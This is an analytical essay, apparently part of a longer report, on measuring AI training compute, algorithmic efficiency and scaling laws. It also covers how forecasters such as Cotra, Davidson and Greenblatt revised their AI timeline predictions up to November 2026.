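The hardware method works well when its inputs are known. Meta reported that training the largest Llama 3 model took 30.84 million hours on H100 chips, with utilisation of about 40%. An H100 can do 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Multiplying these figures gives 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 15% more than Meta's own figure. For GPT-4, outsiders relied on a 2023 report by the research firm SemiAnalysis that OpenAI had used about 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days at roughly a third of peak speed. That comes to about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the reported number of chips or days is wrong, the estimate is wrong in proportion.

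For some closed models, there is no credible report of the hardware, so Epoch has estimated their compute from how much other models needed to reach similar benchmark scores. These estimates are useless for measuring algorithmic progress because they assume that the closed model turned compute into ability about as efficiently as its peers did, which is what the forecaster wants to find out.

Epoch grades its estimates by confidence, from those probably within a factor of three to speculative ones that could be off by a factor of 30. If the first and last models in a four-year series are each uncertain by a factor of three, their ratio could be off by a factor of nine, which changes the yearly growth rate by a factor of 1.7, almost exactly the gap between threefold and 5.3-fold growth in the example. Outsiders also can't tell from a chip count how a company divided a cluster's time between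 pretraining, reinforcement learning and failed runs.

Even a loose limit from a developer can therefore be more informative than a careful outside estimate. McCandlish's limit of 10²⁶ FLOP for most of the Claude models released in 2026 is only five times the estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI trained about four years earlier. That is growth of at most about 1.5-fold a year. Unless Anthropic's largest models are among the exceptions, little of their improvement over GPT-4 came from physical compute.

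### Scaling laws fitted across public models

In 2024 Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto proposed a way to study scaling using benchmark scores from about 80 models that others had already trained, which they called observational scaling laws. Scores on different tests were correlated, so the team could summarize them with a few underlying capability measures. One measure accounted for about 80% of the variation between models, and three accounted for about 97%.

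Within a family of models, such as Meta's Llama 2, capability S rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

S = θ × log(C) + ν

Each family has its own slope θ and starting level ν. An S-shaped curve then converts S into accuracy on a harder task. The team fitted such curves to weaker models and used them to predict GPT-4's performance on tasks that require an AI agent to take several steps.

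A forecaster can use the same equations to restate one family's compute in terms of another's. Suppose capability rises by one unit for every tenfold increase in Llama 2's compute, and another family scores half a unit higher at the same compute. Llama 2 would need 10^0.5, or about 3.2, times as much compute to match that family's score.

The weakness is that θ and ν absorb every difference between the families, so a factor of 3.2 could come from cleaner text, a better split or practice on questions that resemble the benchmarks. Estimating the two numbers also requires the compute of several models in the family, so for GPT-4 the team could relate capability to task accuracy but not compute to capability. A forecaster needs both relationships to get from a projected budget to a date. A successor called Sloth, by Felipe Maia Polo and colleagues, needs fewer models from each family because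 it uses the same slopes for all of them and lets only the starting level differ. But it requires parameter and token counts, which the leading laboratories do not publish.

Because the compute figures were missing, Ivanov measured the losses of open-weight models directly. The part of the yearly gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) that loss didn't explain is again a remainder, this time associated with release date.

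### Controlled training runs

Researchers who train the models themselves can change one thing at a time. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) chose an openly published model recipe and an open text collection to represent each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on combinations of the two. They compared the models by their average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because differences in the training text made it unfair to compare losses.

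At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of improvements in training text and model recipes cut the compute needed for a given score by factors of 12.0 and 3.7, respectively. The two improvements hardly depended on each other. Adding their separate effects explained 88% of the variation in scores, so a developer could have gotten most of the benefit of the newer text with a 2019 model design.

This is the cleanest available separation of the effects of text and model design, but GPT-4 used about two million times as much compute as these runs. The two gains multiply to 44-fold over six years, or about 1.9-fold a year. Forecasters usually take a threefold yearly gain from Epoch's data, which would give about 730-fold over the same period. Either the usual figure is too high, or much of the progress appears only in larger models.

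The Chinchilla correction is an example of a gain that a small experiment can easily miss. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the largest budget in this study, the correction saves almost no compute, because the old and new ways of splitting compute between model size and training data coincide there.

Patel and Han give two reasons of their own to suspect that small experiments make text look more important than it is for the largest models. First, much research on model design has made large runs possible by keeping training from becoming unstable or running out of memory, and small runs don't have those problems. Second, careful filtering may matter less for a large model, which has capacity to spare for mediocre text. A developer who filters hard also has to repeat the remaining text dozens of times, which is a bigger drawback at the frontier, where models may train on up to 100 times the Chinchilla ratio.

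Forecasts depend on how much of the progress came from better text, because that kind of progress may not continue in the same way as the other. Developers can improve the text only so much by filtering the same web, so if text has driven most of the gains, pretraining could stall unless synthetic text works. However, Ryan Greenblatt told Patel that automated researchers could choose between text collections by training on each and comparing the results.

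### Whether progress has sped up

Outsiders can more reliably infer whether the pace of progress has changed. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fitted several curves, including a straight line and a hyperbola, to four public measures of capability and compared how well each curve predicted results it hadn't been fitted to. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures, including the ECI and METR's time horizon, which tracks the length of tasks that models can complete.

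Epoch attributes the 2024 acceleration in the ECI trend to reasoning models, which appeared at about the same time. Timing is often the only evidence outsiders have about causes, and it can fit more than one explanation. In a late-2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a running page begun in 2024), nostalgebraist separated the trend by company and found that only OpenAI's models accelerated in 2024. The rate of improvement of Anthropic's models also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025.

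Many people have credited Anthropic's speed-up to coding agents helping with research, but nobody explained OpenAI's 2024 speed-up that way, because agents were too weak then. nostalgebraist asks why large-scale reinforcement learning, which may have reached Anthropic a year after OpenAI, couldn't explain both. The frontier is not moving four times as fast as the original trend, as it should be if agents had caused a second acceleration on top of the first.

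That is a reasonable reading of the public scores, but Anthropic was already gaining a good deal from later stages of training between Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. METR's assessment also points to AI's contribution to research, though outsiders cannot check how strongly the data favour that explanation because of the redactions.

### The break in OpenAI's loss series

Using pretraining loss removes one source of confusion, because reinforcement learning doesn't affect it. Cotra and Denain fitted OpenAI's losses, excluding the unreleased model, with two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

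The fit has four adjustable numbers (two slopes, a starting level and the date of the break), which is a lot for about a dozen models, few of them released after the break. According to Techkoll, METR now puts the increase at four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted. METR has also compared OpenAI's series with Anthropic's. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because its loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat.

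A forecaster must choose which rate to extend. OpenAI's unreleased model had a loss of 0.732, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities to begin at about 0.70.

| Rate extended | Fall per year | Time from 0.732 to 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Trend until February 2026 | 0.022 | 17 months |
| Average from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.041 | 9 months |
| Trend since February 2026 | 0.156 | 2.5 months |

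The recent trend is the right choice only if whatever caused the break is still operating. If 2026 was a burst of catching up after a slow period, the average is the right one to use.

### Why the loss might have fallen faster

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues for catching up. It was widely known that OpenAI had failed for about two years to scale up pretraining. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud, which appeared around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On gw's account, OpenAI fixed its problems with large runs, applied the improvements its researchers had accumulated, and then used computing capacity that had been growing all the while. Outside estimates put the largest runs at three or four months each, which fits the five or six months that gw infers between Spud and GPT-6.2. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened,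 but calls it the null hypothesis that other explanations have to beat.

A rough calculation supports it. The formula for reducible loss converts a fall in loss into a rise in effective compute, but only if the forecaster knows the irreducible loss of the test text. Nobody outside OpenAI knows it for this code. It must be below 0.68 if OpenAI is right to expect losses that low. Here is what the fall from 0.91 for GPT-4 to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra implies, borrowing the exponent of 0.178 from web text:

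| Assumed irreducible loss | Implied rise in effective compute |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 5-fold |
| 0.50 | 13-fold |
| 0.65 | 120-fold |

At the measured rate of 10.7-fold a year, effective compute would have risen about 6,000-fold between the two releases. By this estimate, OpenAI's pretraining was still well behind the general trend in November 2026, even after the fast months. These figures are rough, because the exponent could be quite different for code and the newer model may be overtrained. But they are not evidence that pretraining had moved ahead of where steady progress would have put it.

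The catch-up could have come mainly from compute or from algorithms. Mowshowitz quotes Tenobrus, of METR, who thinks a very large part of the acceleration in AI research comes from using compute more efficiently, and so prefers to base limits on loss rather than compute. If that is right, a forecast based on chips would have missed most of the change. If the gain came instead from a delayed increase in the size of training runs, it will fade once OpenAI has used the capacity it built up.

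The choice of training text is another possible explanation. Raschka expects some future gains in pretraining to come from unglamorous decisions such as how much code to include. More code in training would lower the loss on OpenAI's codebase without making the model better at much else. Ivanov's results for open-weight models count against this explanation, but those models' losses agreed less closely on individual datasets, and OpenAI's chart uses only one.

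Release dates could also distort the slope. If OpenAI had shortened the delay between pretraining a model and releasing it by six months during the nine months after the break, 15 months of progress would have appeared in nine. That would raise the slope by a factor of 1.7, which could add to the effect of another cause but couldn't by itself produce a sevenfold increase, or even a fourfold one.

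AI agents that speed up research would be the most important explanation for a forecaster, because they could keep increasing the rate. The loss series is consistent with that explanation, but also with others. A backlog released all at once produces the same bend as researchers starting to work several times faster, and distinguishing the two requires either later data points or a record of smaller experiments. Cotra and Denain discuss which further data would help. The compute used for each model is the obvious place to start.

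### The tokeniser and the small test set

If OpenAI didn't correct its chart for the change of tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the chart exaggerates the break, because the change came while the loss was falling slowly. If the new tokeniser used 5% fewer tokens, the correction would lower every loss from GPT-4o onwards by 5% and raise the earlier rate of decline from 0.022 a year to between 0.035 and 0.04. The later rate would then be about four times the earlier one instead of seven.

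The remedy is to measure loss per byte of text, which doesn't depend on how a tokeniser divides it:

loss per byte = loss per token × number of tokens / number of bytes

OpenAI could make the correction possible by publishing how many tokens each tokeniser produces from the test text, without showing anyone the code.

The small test set is probably a lesser problem. All the models predict the same text, so a hard passage raises every model's loss, and the effect largely cancels out when models are compared. But the code in a small sample may not be typical. If it contains a lot of one style of program, a model that had seen more of that style would look better than it is. Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement, according to Mowshowitz, who doubts it. Anthropic's losses also fell smoothly on different text, which makes it unlikely that the whole decline is an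 artefact but gives little evidence about the sharpness of OpenAI's break.

### Measuring gains at last year's scale

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, asks laboratories for a different kind of figure. A software intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves algorithms, the better algorithms produce better AI, and progress accelerates even though computing hardware barely grows. In many models of this loop the outcome depends on

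r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

If r is above 1, progress accelerates. If it is below 1, diminishing returns win and progress slows.

Estimates of r come from years when compute grew quickly. If a company discovers a technique that works better at larger scale and then scales up its training runs, part of the measured gain comes from the extra compute. During a software intelligence explosion there would be little extra compute, so the same discovery would produce a smaller gain.

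The size of the error depends on how a company measures the gain from new algorithms. Davidson supposes that a company trains its best model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The natural method is to estimate how much compute the 2025 algorithms would have needed to match the 2026 model. If they would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP, the gain is 10²⁶ / (3 × 10²⁵), or about 3.3-fold. The better method for this purpose is to train a model with the 2026 algorithms and only 10²⁵ FLOP, then estimate how much compute the 2025 algorithms would need to match it. If they would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the gain is 2.5-fold.

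Davidson guesses that rumours of tenfold yearly efficiency gains come from the natural method. He expects the correction to be small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and compute doesn't grow much in that time. With his invented numbers, the growth rate falls by 24% when measured in logarithms, and r falls by the same proportion. An r of 2 would stay above the threshold of 1, but any estimate between 1 and about 1.3 would drop below it, changing the forecast from an explosion to a slowdown.

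Outsiders face a larger error than the companies do because they compare models built years apart. For example, anyone who measured the benefit of the Chinchilla correction at 10²⁶ FLOP would badly overstate how much it helped when DeepMind found it.

The example of the two histories also changes if gains from algorithms depend on scale. Suppose that part of the threefold yearly gain from algorithms grows with compute as C^0.45, as the saving from the Chinchilla split does. When compute growth falls from threefold to 1.5-fold a year, the gain from algorithms drops to 2.2-fold, and the threshold is reached after 5.8 years instead of 4.6. A forecaster who knew exactly how fast compute and algorithms had been improving, but assumed algorithms would keep improving at the same rate, would still predict the threshold more than a year too early.

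Davidson wants AI companies to publish the data behind this comparison. They could do so as a ratio, without describing the algorithms.

### The least a laboratory would have to disclose

Most of the disputes above depend on one or two numbers that a laboratory already has or could get from a modest experiment. Competitors would learn something from each number, if published, but much less than from a full training recipe.

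| Disputed claim | Smallest disclosure that would test it | Result that would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Extra compute caused the fall in OpenAI's loss in 2026 | Pretraining compute of GPT-6.2 Astra divided by that of GPT-5.2 | A ratio close to 1 |
| OpenAI was catching up on two years of delayed research | Best loss each quarter since 2023 in small research runs of a fixed size | Little improvement before 2026, then a rapid fall |
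| The change of tokeniser exaggerates the break | Number of tokens each tokeniser produces from the test code | Nearly equal counts |
| The newer models only look better because they trained on more code | The same models' losses on a text that isn't code | A break of similar size |
| Anthropic sped up because large-scale reinforcement learning arrived late | Compute spent on reinforcement learning each quarter since 2024, as a share of the total | No large rise around late 2025 |
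| Loss still follows a smooth scaling law at the frontier | Losses of the small planning runs and the flagship, with compute as a fraction of the flagship's | A flagship far from the curve |
| About 20 tokens per parameter is still the best use of training compute | The best ratio found at two large budgets | A ratio far from 20, or one that changes with the budget |
| Better text has contributed more than better model design | Score of a current design trained on text collected in 2023, at a large budget | A score close to that of the current model |
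| Algorithmic gains shrink when compute stops growing | Efficiency gain of this year's algorithms at last year's compute | A gain as large as at this year's compute |

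## What forecasters changed and why

In August 2022, five months after DeepMind published the Chinchilla results, Cotra moved her own median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. She did this even though she accepted that Chinchilla raised the amount of text a brain-sized model needs, which should have made her method give a later date.

### Cotra's reasons in 2022

| Probability of transformative AI | Date in 2020 | Date in August 2022 |
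|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 2032 | about 2026 |
| 15% | 2036 | 2030 |
| 50% | about 2050 | about 2040 |
| 60% | about 2064 | 2050 |

Her probability of transformative AI by 2036 rose from 15% to 35%. She gave seven reasons for the earlier dates, roughly in order of importance:

1. She lowered the threshold. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost any job a person can do remotely, especially science. She now thought it would be enough to automate most AI research, because much faster AI research would soon produce systems that could do the rest.
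2. A model that only has to speed up AI research might not need to learn new skills as efficiently as a person does. That made training on short tasks more plausible.
3. She gave explicit weight to simply scaling up language models, which get feedback about once a second. Her short-horizon anchor had assumed an average of 32 seconds.
4. Useful AI would attract investment and help with research, so progress could run ahead of the trends she had extrapolated.
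5. Deep learning had gone two more years without hitting a wall.
6. Some benchmark scores had risen faster than forecasters predicted.
7. She had underestimated how much computing a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten.

She gave fewer reasons for later dates, among them Chinchilla and her surprise that companies weren't selling more products built on language models. She thought the reasons for earlier dates were much stronger.

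The date-shift formula gives a rough idea of the sizes involved, at the 3.6-fold annual growth in effective compute that forecasters then assumed:

| Change to the forecast | Effect on the requirement or its cost | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| Data grows in proportion to model size (Hilton's example) | 10 times higher | 1.8 years later |
| Corrected price of computing | 9.4 times lower | 1.7 years earlier |
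| Horizon of 1 second instead of 32 seconds | 32 times lower | 2.7 years earlier |
| Horizon of 32 seconds instead of 8.8 hours | 990 times lower | 5.4 years earlier |

Correcting the price of computing, the last reason on Cotra's list, is enough to cancel the effect of Chinchilla almost exactly. Moving weight from medium horizons to short ones has three times the effect. The shifts can't simply be added, because she averaged over several anchors and each change affects only some of them.

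Chinchilla's exponent was a reason for delay, but its test score probably helped to bring her date forward, through the sixth reason. A commenter pointed out that the sense of surprisingly fast progress came mostly from two benchmarks. One was MMLU, where Chinchilla had beaten the forecast for June 2023.

Cotra's numbers were too rough to show the net effect, and a shift of a year or two would be undetectable. She called them volatile and said her 2020 estimates would have been meaningfully different on different days. Several readers noticed that a 10% chance by 2026 and 15% by 2030 implies a lower yearly chance in the late 2020s than in the years before, which is hard to justify.

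She later moved her median again, to 2031 or 2032, though for a somewhat weaker milestone than transformative AI. The 2020 model had given a 9% to 11% probability of transformative AI by those years.

### Other forecasts in the spring of 2022

Forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, brought their median date for general AI forward by about a decade in the spring of 2022. The timing fits Chinchilla, which DeepMind published on March 29, but also several other results. Google published PaLM on April 4, and OpenAI released the image generator DALL-E 2 two days later. In May DeepMind presented Gato, a single network that could play video games, caption images and control a robot arm. At the end of June, Google's Minerva solved about half of a set of competition mathematics problems, a score that forecasters hadn't expected for another three years.

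A community median doesn't show why each forecaster moved, so nobody can tell how much of the decade each result explains. But Chinchilla probably explains little of it, because the compute it saved at Gopher's scale was equivalent to about half a year. Google trained PaLM without Chinchilla's correction, on fewer than two tokens per parameter, so forecasters who were impressed by its results were, if anything, responding to how well the old recipe still worked.

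Some individuals did give Chinchilla as a reason. One participant in the online discussions said they had shortened their timelines because the paper implied that human brains, too, have seen too little text for their size, so a much smaller model might match them. Others left their estimates alone. A note added in mid-2022 to *Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021) says that the analysis ignores models like Chinchilla and that the author hadn't checked how they should affect the numbers. The note still calls the broad conclusions reasonable.

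Forecasters also influence one another. The post *Updating my AI timelines* gives technical reasons for moving earlier, such as having underestimated the returns to scaling and how quickly large companies might raise their training budgets to $10–100 billion. It also treats almost everyone else's move to earlier dates as evidence, even after allowing for the bandwagon effect. Cotra described pressure to move earlier because most of her friends already believed in short timelines, and pressure against a large revision because it would make her earlier judgement look worse. When forecasters copy one another this much, ten revised forecasts may reflect only two or three independent readings of the evidence.

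### The growth rate that Bio Anchors got wrong

In 2026, Astral Codex Ten examined why Bio Anchors had given a date that now seemed about twenty years too late. The main error was underestimating algorithmic progress. Cotra and Davidson had expected algorithms to make training about 1.3 times as efficient each year, but Epoch AI's data put the figure at 3.0. They were close on spending and the price of computing, but left out the growing length of training runs. Together, these errors explain why they forecast 3.6-fold annual growth in effective compute instead of 10.7-fold.

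The table shows how much each error matters over the twelve orders of magnitude that Bio Anchors had to cover. The expected growth in physical compute is 2.8-fold a year (3.6 divided by 1.3).

| Assumptions | Growth in effective compute per year | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| As expected in the early 2020s | 3.6-fold | 21.6 |
| As expected, plus a single fourfold saving from Chinchilla | 3.6-fold | 20.5 |
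| Physical compute corrected | 4.7-fold | 17.9 |
| Algorithmic progress corrected | 8.3-fold | 13.1 |
| Both corrected | 10.7-fold | 11.7 |

Correcting algorithmic progress alone removes eight and a half years. A fourfold saving, the largest that Ho and colleagues calculated for Chinchilla, removes one.

The Chinchilla correction is itself algorithmic progress, so it must explain part of the underestimate. From 2020 to 2025, growth of 3.0-fold a year instead of 1.3-fold compounds to a 65-fold difference. If Chinchilla's whole saving, a factor of two to four, fell within those years, it would explain between a sixth and a third of the difference on a logarithmic scale.

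Its effect on the measured growth rate is smaller, because Epoch's study of algorithmic progress covers about a decade of models. A fourfold gain spread over ten years adds 15% a year. Without that gain, the measured rate would have been about 2.6-fold instead of threefold, and the wait in the bottom row of the table would be 12.4 years instead of 11.7. Cotra's estimate would still have been far too low if DeepMind had never run its experiments.

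The low estimate had two other causes. Cotra relied mainly on a study by Hernandez and Brown, who measured how much less compute newer image classifiers needed to match AlexNet, a network from 2012. The compute needed halved every 16 months, a gain of about 1.7-fold a year. She then lengthened the halving time to between two and three years, partly because researchers can aim directly at a benchmark but can't yet aim at a transformative task. That adjustment accounts for nearly a third of the gap between 3.0 and 1.3 (again in logarithms), and the choice of an image task accounts for the rest. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research found that measured progress can be ten times faster on hard tasks, where much remains to improve, than on easy ones like matching AlexNet.

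Cotra had warned that algorithmic progress was the part of her model she had spent the least time on. When she published her 2022 update, a commenter asked whether she still assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubled every two and a half years, since Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI was suggesting a doubling every year. Using Sevilla's rate would have moved her forecast date more than five years earlier. None of her seven reasons for changing the date was simply that algorithms were improving faster than she had assumed. The closest was the fourth, on the feedback from investment and automation. She moved her date in the right direction, but largely for reasons other than faster algorithmic progress, which later turned out to matter most.

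### Crox's rerun of Davidson's model

Davidson's 2023 model put the median date for human-level AI at 2043, compared with 2053 in Bio Anchors. In 2025 John Crox replaced the model's growth rates with Epoch's measurements for 2020 to 2025 and the latest projections of what AI companies planned to build. According to Astral Codex Ten, the updated model gave a date of 2030.

This is good evidence that growth rates, rather than the comparison with the brain, made the old forecast late. It is weaker evidence for 2030 itself, because the measured rate comes from years when companies raised their spending very quickly, a pace they can't sustain for long. Many people in 2026 also believed in a date around 2030, but their agreement doesn't confirm it, since the same years shaped their beliefs.

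The choice of anchor mattered surprisingly little. Keeping only the brain-sized anchor with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the original result, because the high and low anchors roughly cancel. But Bio Anchors was overconfident, giving less than a 10% probability to dates as early as the 2026 median. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research had identified one cause years earlier. The model treated the price trend and the rate of algorithmic progress as fixed numbers. If Cotra had given each a probability distribution, as she did for the data exponent, the model would have assigned a higher probability to early dates.

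### Lower confidence in scaling laws

In September 2022, the commenter jacob_cannell replied to Nardo that people were drawing the wrong lesson from Chinchilla, and that the main update should be to trust scaling laws less in general. A law fitted to one kind of network, trained on unsorted web text, may not apply to another kind of network or to better text.

DeepSeek's different exponents for different texts support part of this, as does the wide disagreement between equally good fits. But lower confidence in a law can't support jacob_cannell's firm conclusion that such models would never reach general intelligence, because it should make a forecaster less sure of both failure and success. In its 2026 retrospective, Astral Codex Ten judges that the scaling laws have mostly held, in the sense that progress has stayed smooth and measurable.

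A forecaster who trusts a scaling law less should widen the forecast rather than move its centre. Suppose the compute requirement is uncertain by one order of magnitude (one standard deviation, on a bell curve). If compute grows 3.6-fold a year, that is 1.8 years, and the chance of reaching the threshold at least five years before the median date is about 0.3%. If, after Chinchilla, the forecaster decides that two orders of magnitude is more accurate, that chance rises to 8%, as does the chance of reaching it at least five years late. For anyone deciding how soon to prepare, this could matter more than moving the median by six months.

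Nardo expected the uncertainty to shrink. Mistakes in scaling laws were expensive, and DeepMind had shown that such mistakes could be found and fixed, so Nardo predicted that researchers would keep investigating and publish new laws within months. It was reasonable to expect more research, but within a year the leading laboratories had stopped publishing, so outsiders had little chance to regain their confidence.

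### Task lengths and reinforcement learning

Forecasters in 2025 and 2026 relied much less on loss. METR's time horizon gave them a more direct measure of capability. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that a model completes 50% of the time. A forecaster can extend the trend in time horizons to month-long tasks without knowing a model's parameter count, training tokens or compute.

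In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt assumed that the length of tasks models can do would double every 170 days. He estimated that models would reach month-long tasks with 80% reliability in four years, or between eight and nine doublings, after which automation might start to speed up AI research substantially. Over 2025 he moved his median for the full automation of AI research from about January 2032 to about January 2034. He also noted that GPT-5 probably didn't rest on a much better pretrained model, which he took as some evidence that OpenAI saw weak returns from pretraining compared with reinforcement learning. Pretraining affected his thinking through this guess about OpenAI's choices, since there was no published scaling law to consult.

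The task-length trend then sped up. In January 2026, the best model on METR's software tasks, Claude Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of about five hours, and Cotra predicted 24 hours by the end of the year. She admits in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that this forecast already looked much too low by March. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, which, taken literally, meant the horizon had doubled in two months. The estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test the newest models.

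Greenblatt had expected progress in 2026 to be slightly slower than in 2025, but in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) he expects it to be faster. He had thought that models could handle easy-to-check software tasks about four times as long as the METR tasks they could handle. The factor now seemed to be around 20, and possibly well over 100. He also raised his estimate of how useful AI already was for AI research, which moves the date earlier because the threshold is closer and progress towards it is faster.

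### AI-assisted research and the November revisions

The largest recent revisions followed METR's report of November 5, 2026, on the doubled pace of progress at Anthropic.

The next day, Cotra (2026) worked out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* what a doubling implies for researchers. Physical compute hadn't sped up, so algorithmic progress had to more than double, to perhaps two to three times its old rate. Algorithmic progress depends on both researchers' labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or roughly four to nine times. Easy ideas also run out sooner when research goes faster, which raises the figure to about ten. Anthropic's staff informally reported a factor of about 12. Each step depends on a simple model, and Cotra calls the result very uncertain, but she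 thinks the findings point to much shorter timelines than most outside researchers had projected.

On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, moved their forecasts for a Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than go without its AI ones. All of them now expect it in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest in the group, had given it a 50% chance before 2029. The group used several methods:

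| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up reported by staff exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point of the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
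| Keep only the runs of their full model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The first four of these methods don't need a scaling law. The full model uses effective compute, but earlier versions used METR's time horizons, not loss, to set the amount needed for an automated programmer. Three months before, even the group's most aggressive distribution had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7-fold or more by November. When a model assigns such a low probability to what then happens, it may be wrong in ways that filtering its runs can't fix. The group says it reached no strong conclusions about what had gone wrong.

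Davidson (2026) says in *Updates from METR report* that METR's findings, taken at face value, make a strong case for shorter timelines, because AI was both closer to automating research and improving faster than he had thought. He updates only moderately towards expecting an intelligence explosion after research is automated.

These revisions aren't independent, because they rest largely on one assessment of one company. Even Cotra, who works at METR, hadn't seen the unredacted version. Mowshowitz made only minor changes, having already made major ones, and was surprised that others found the result surprising. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, but six weeks before METR published, Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. Forecasters therefore seem to have revised their views in November partly because they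 believed an outside assessor after discounting similar claims from the company.

### After the loss figures

OpenAI published its losses on November 22, after these forecasters had already moved their dates. By early December, there was no clear public case of anyone changing a date because of those losses.

The early reactions were mostly about using loss to limit how fast AI advances. Cotra called loss a natural metric for that purpose, and Kokotajlo thanked OpenAI for sharing more than Anthropic had. Mowshowitz thought the figures should make people more confident that progress was accelerating and would probably keep accelerating, which supports an earlier date, though he didn't give one. Cotra and Denain, writing with their METR colleague Tom Cunningham, focused on how to interpret the faster fall in loss.

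This restraint was reasonable, because anyone who had just accepted that capabilities were advancing at twice the old rate would already expect pretraining to improve, and no published formula converts OpenAI's losses into the date of a Superhuman AI Researcher. The losses add evidence from a second company. But if gw is right that OpenAI was releasing two years of delayed pretraining work, they are weak evidence of whether AI has sped up research at OpenAI too.
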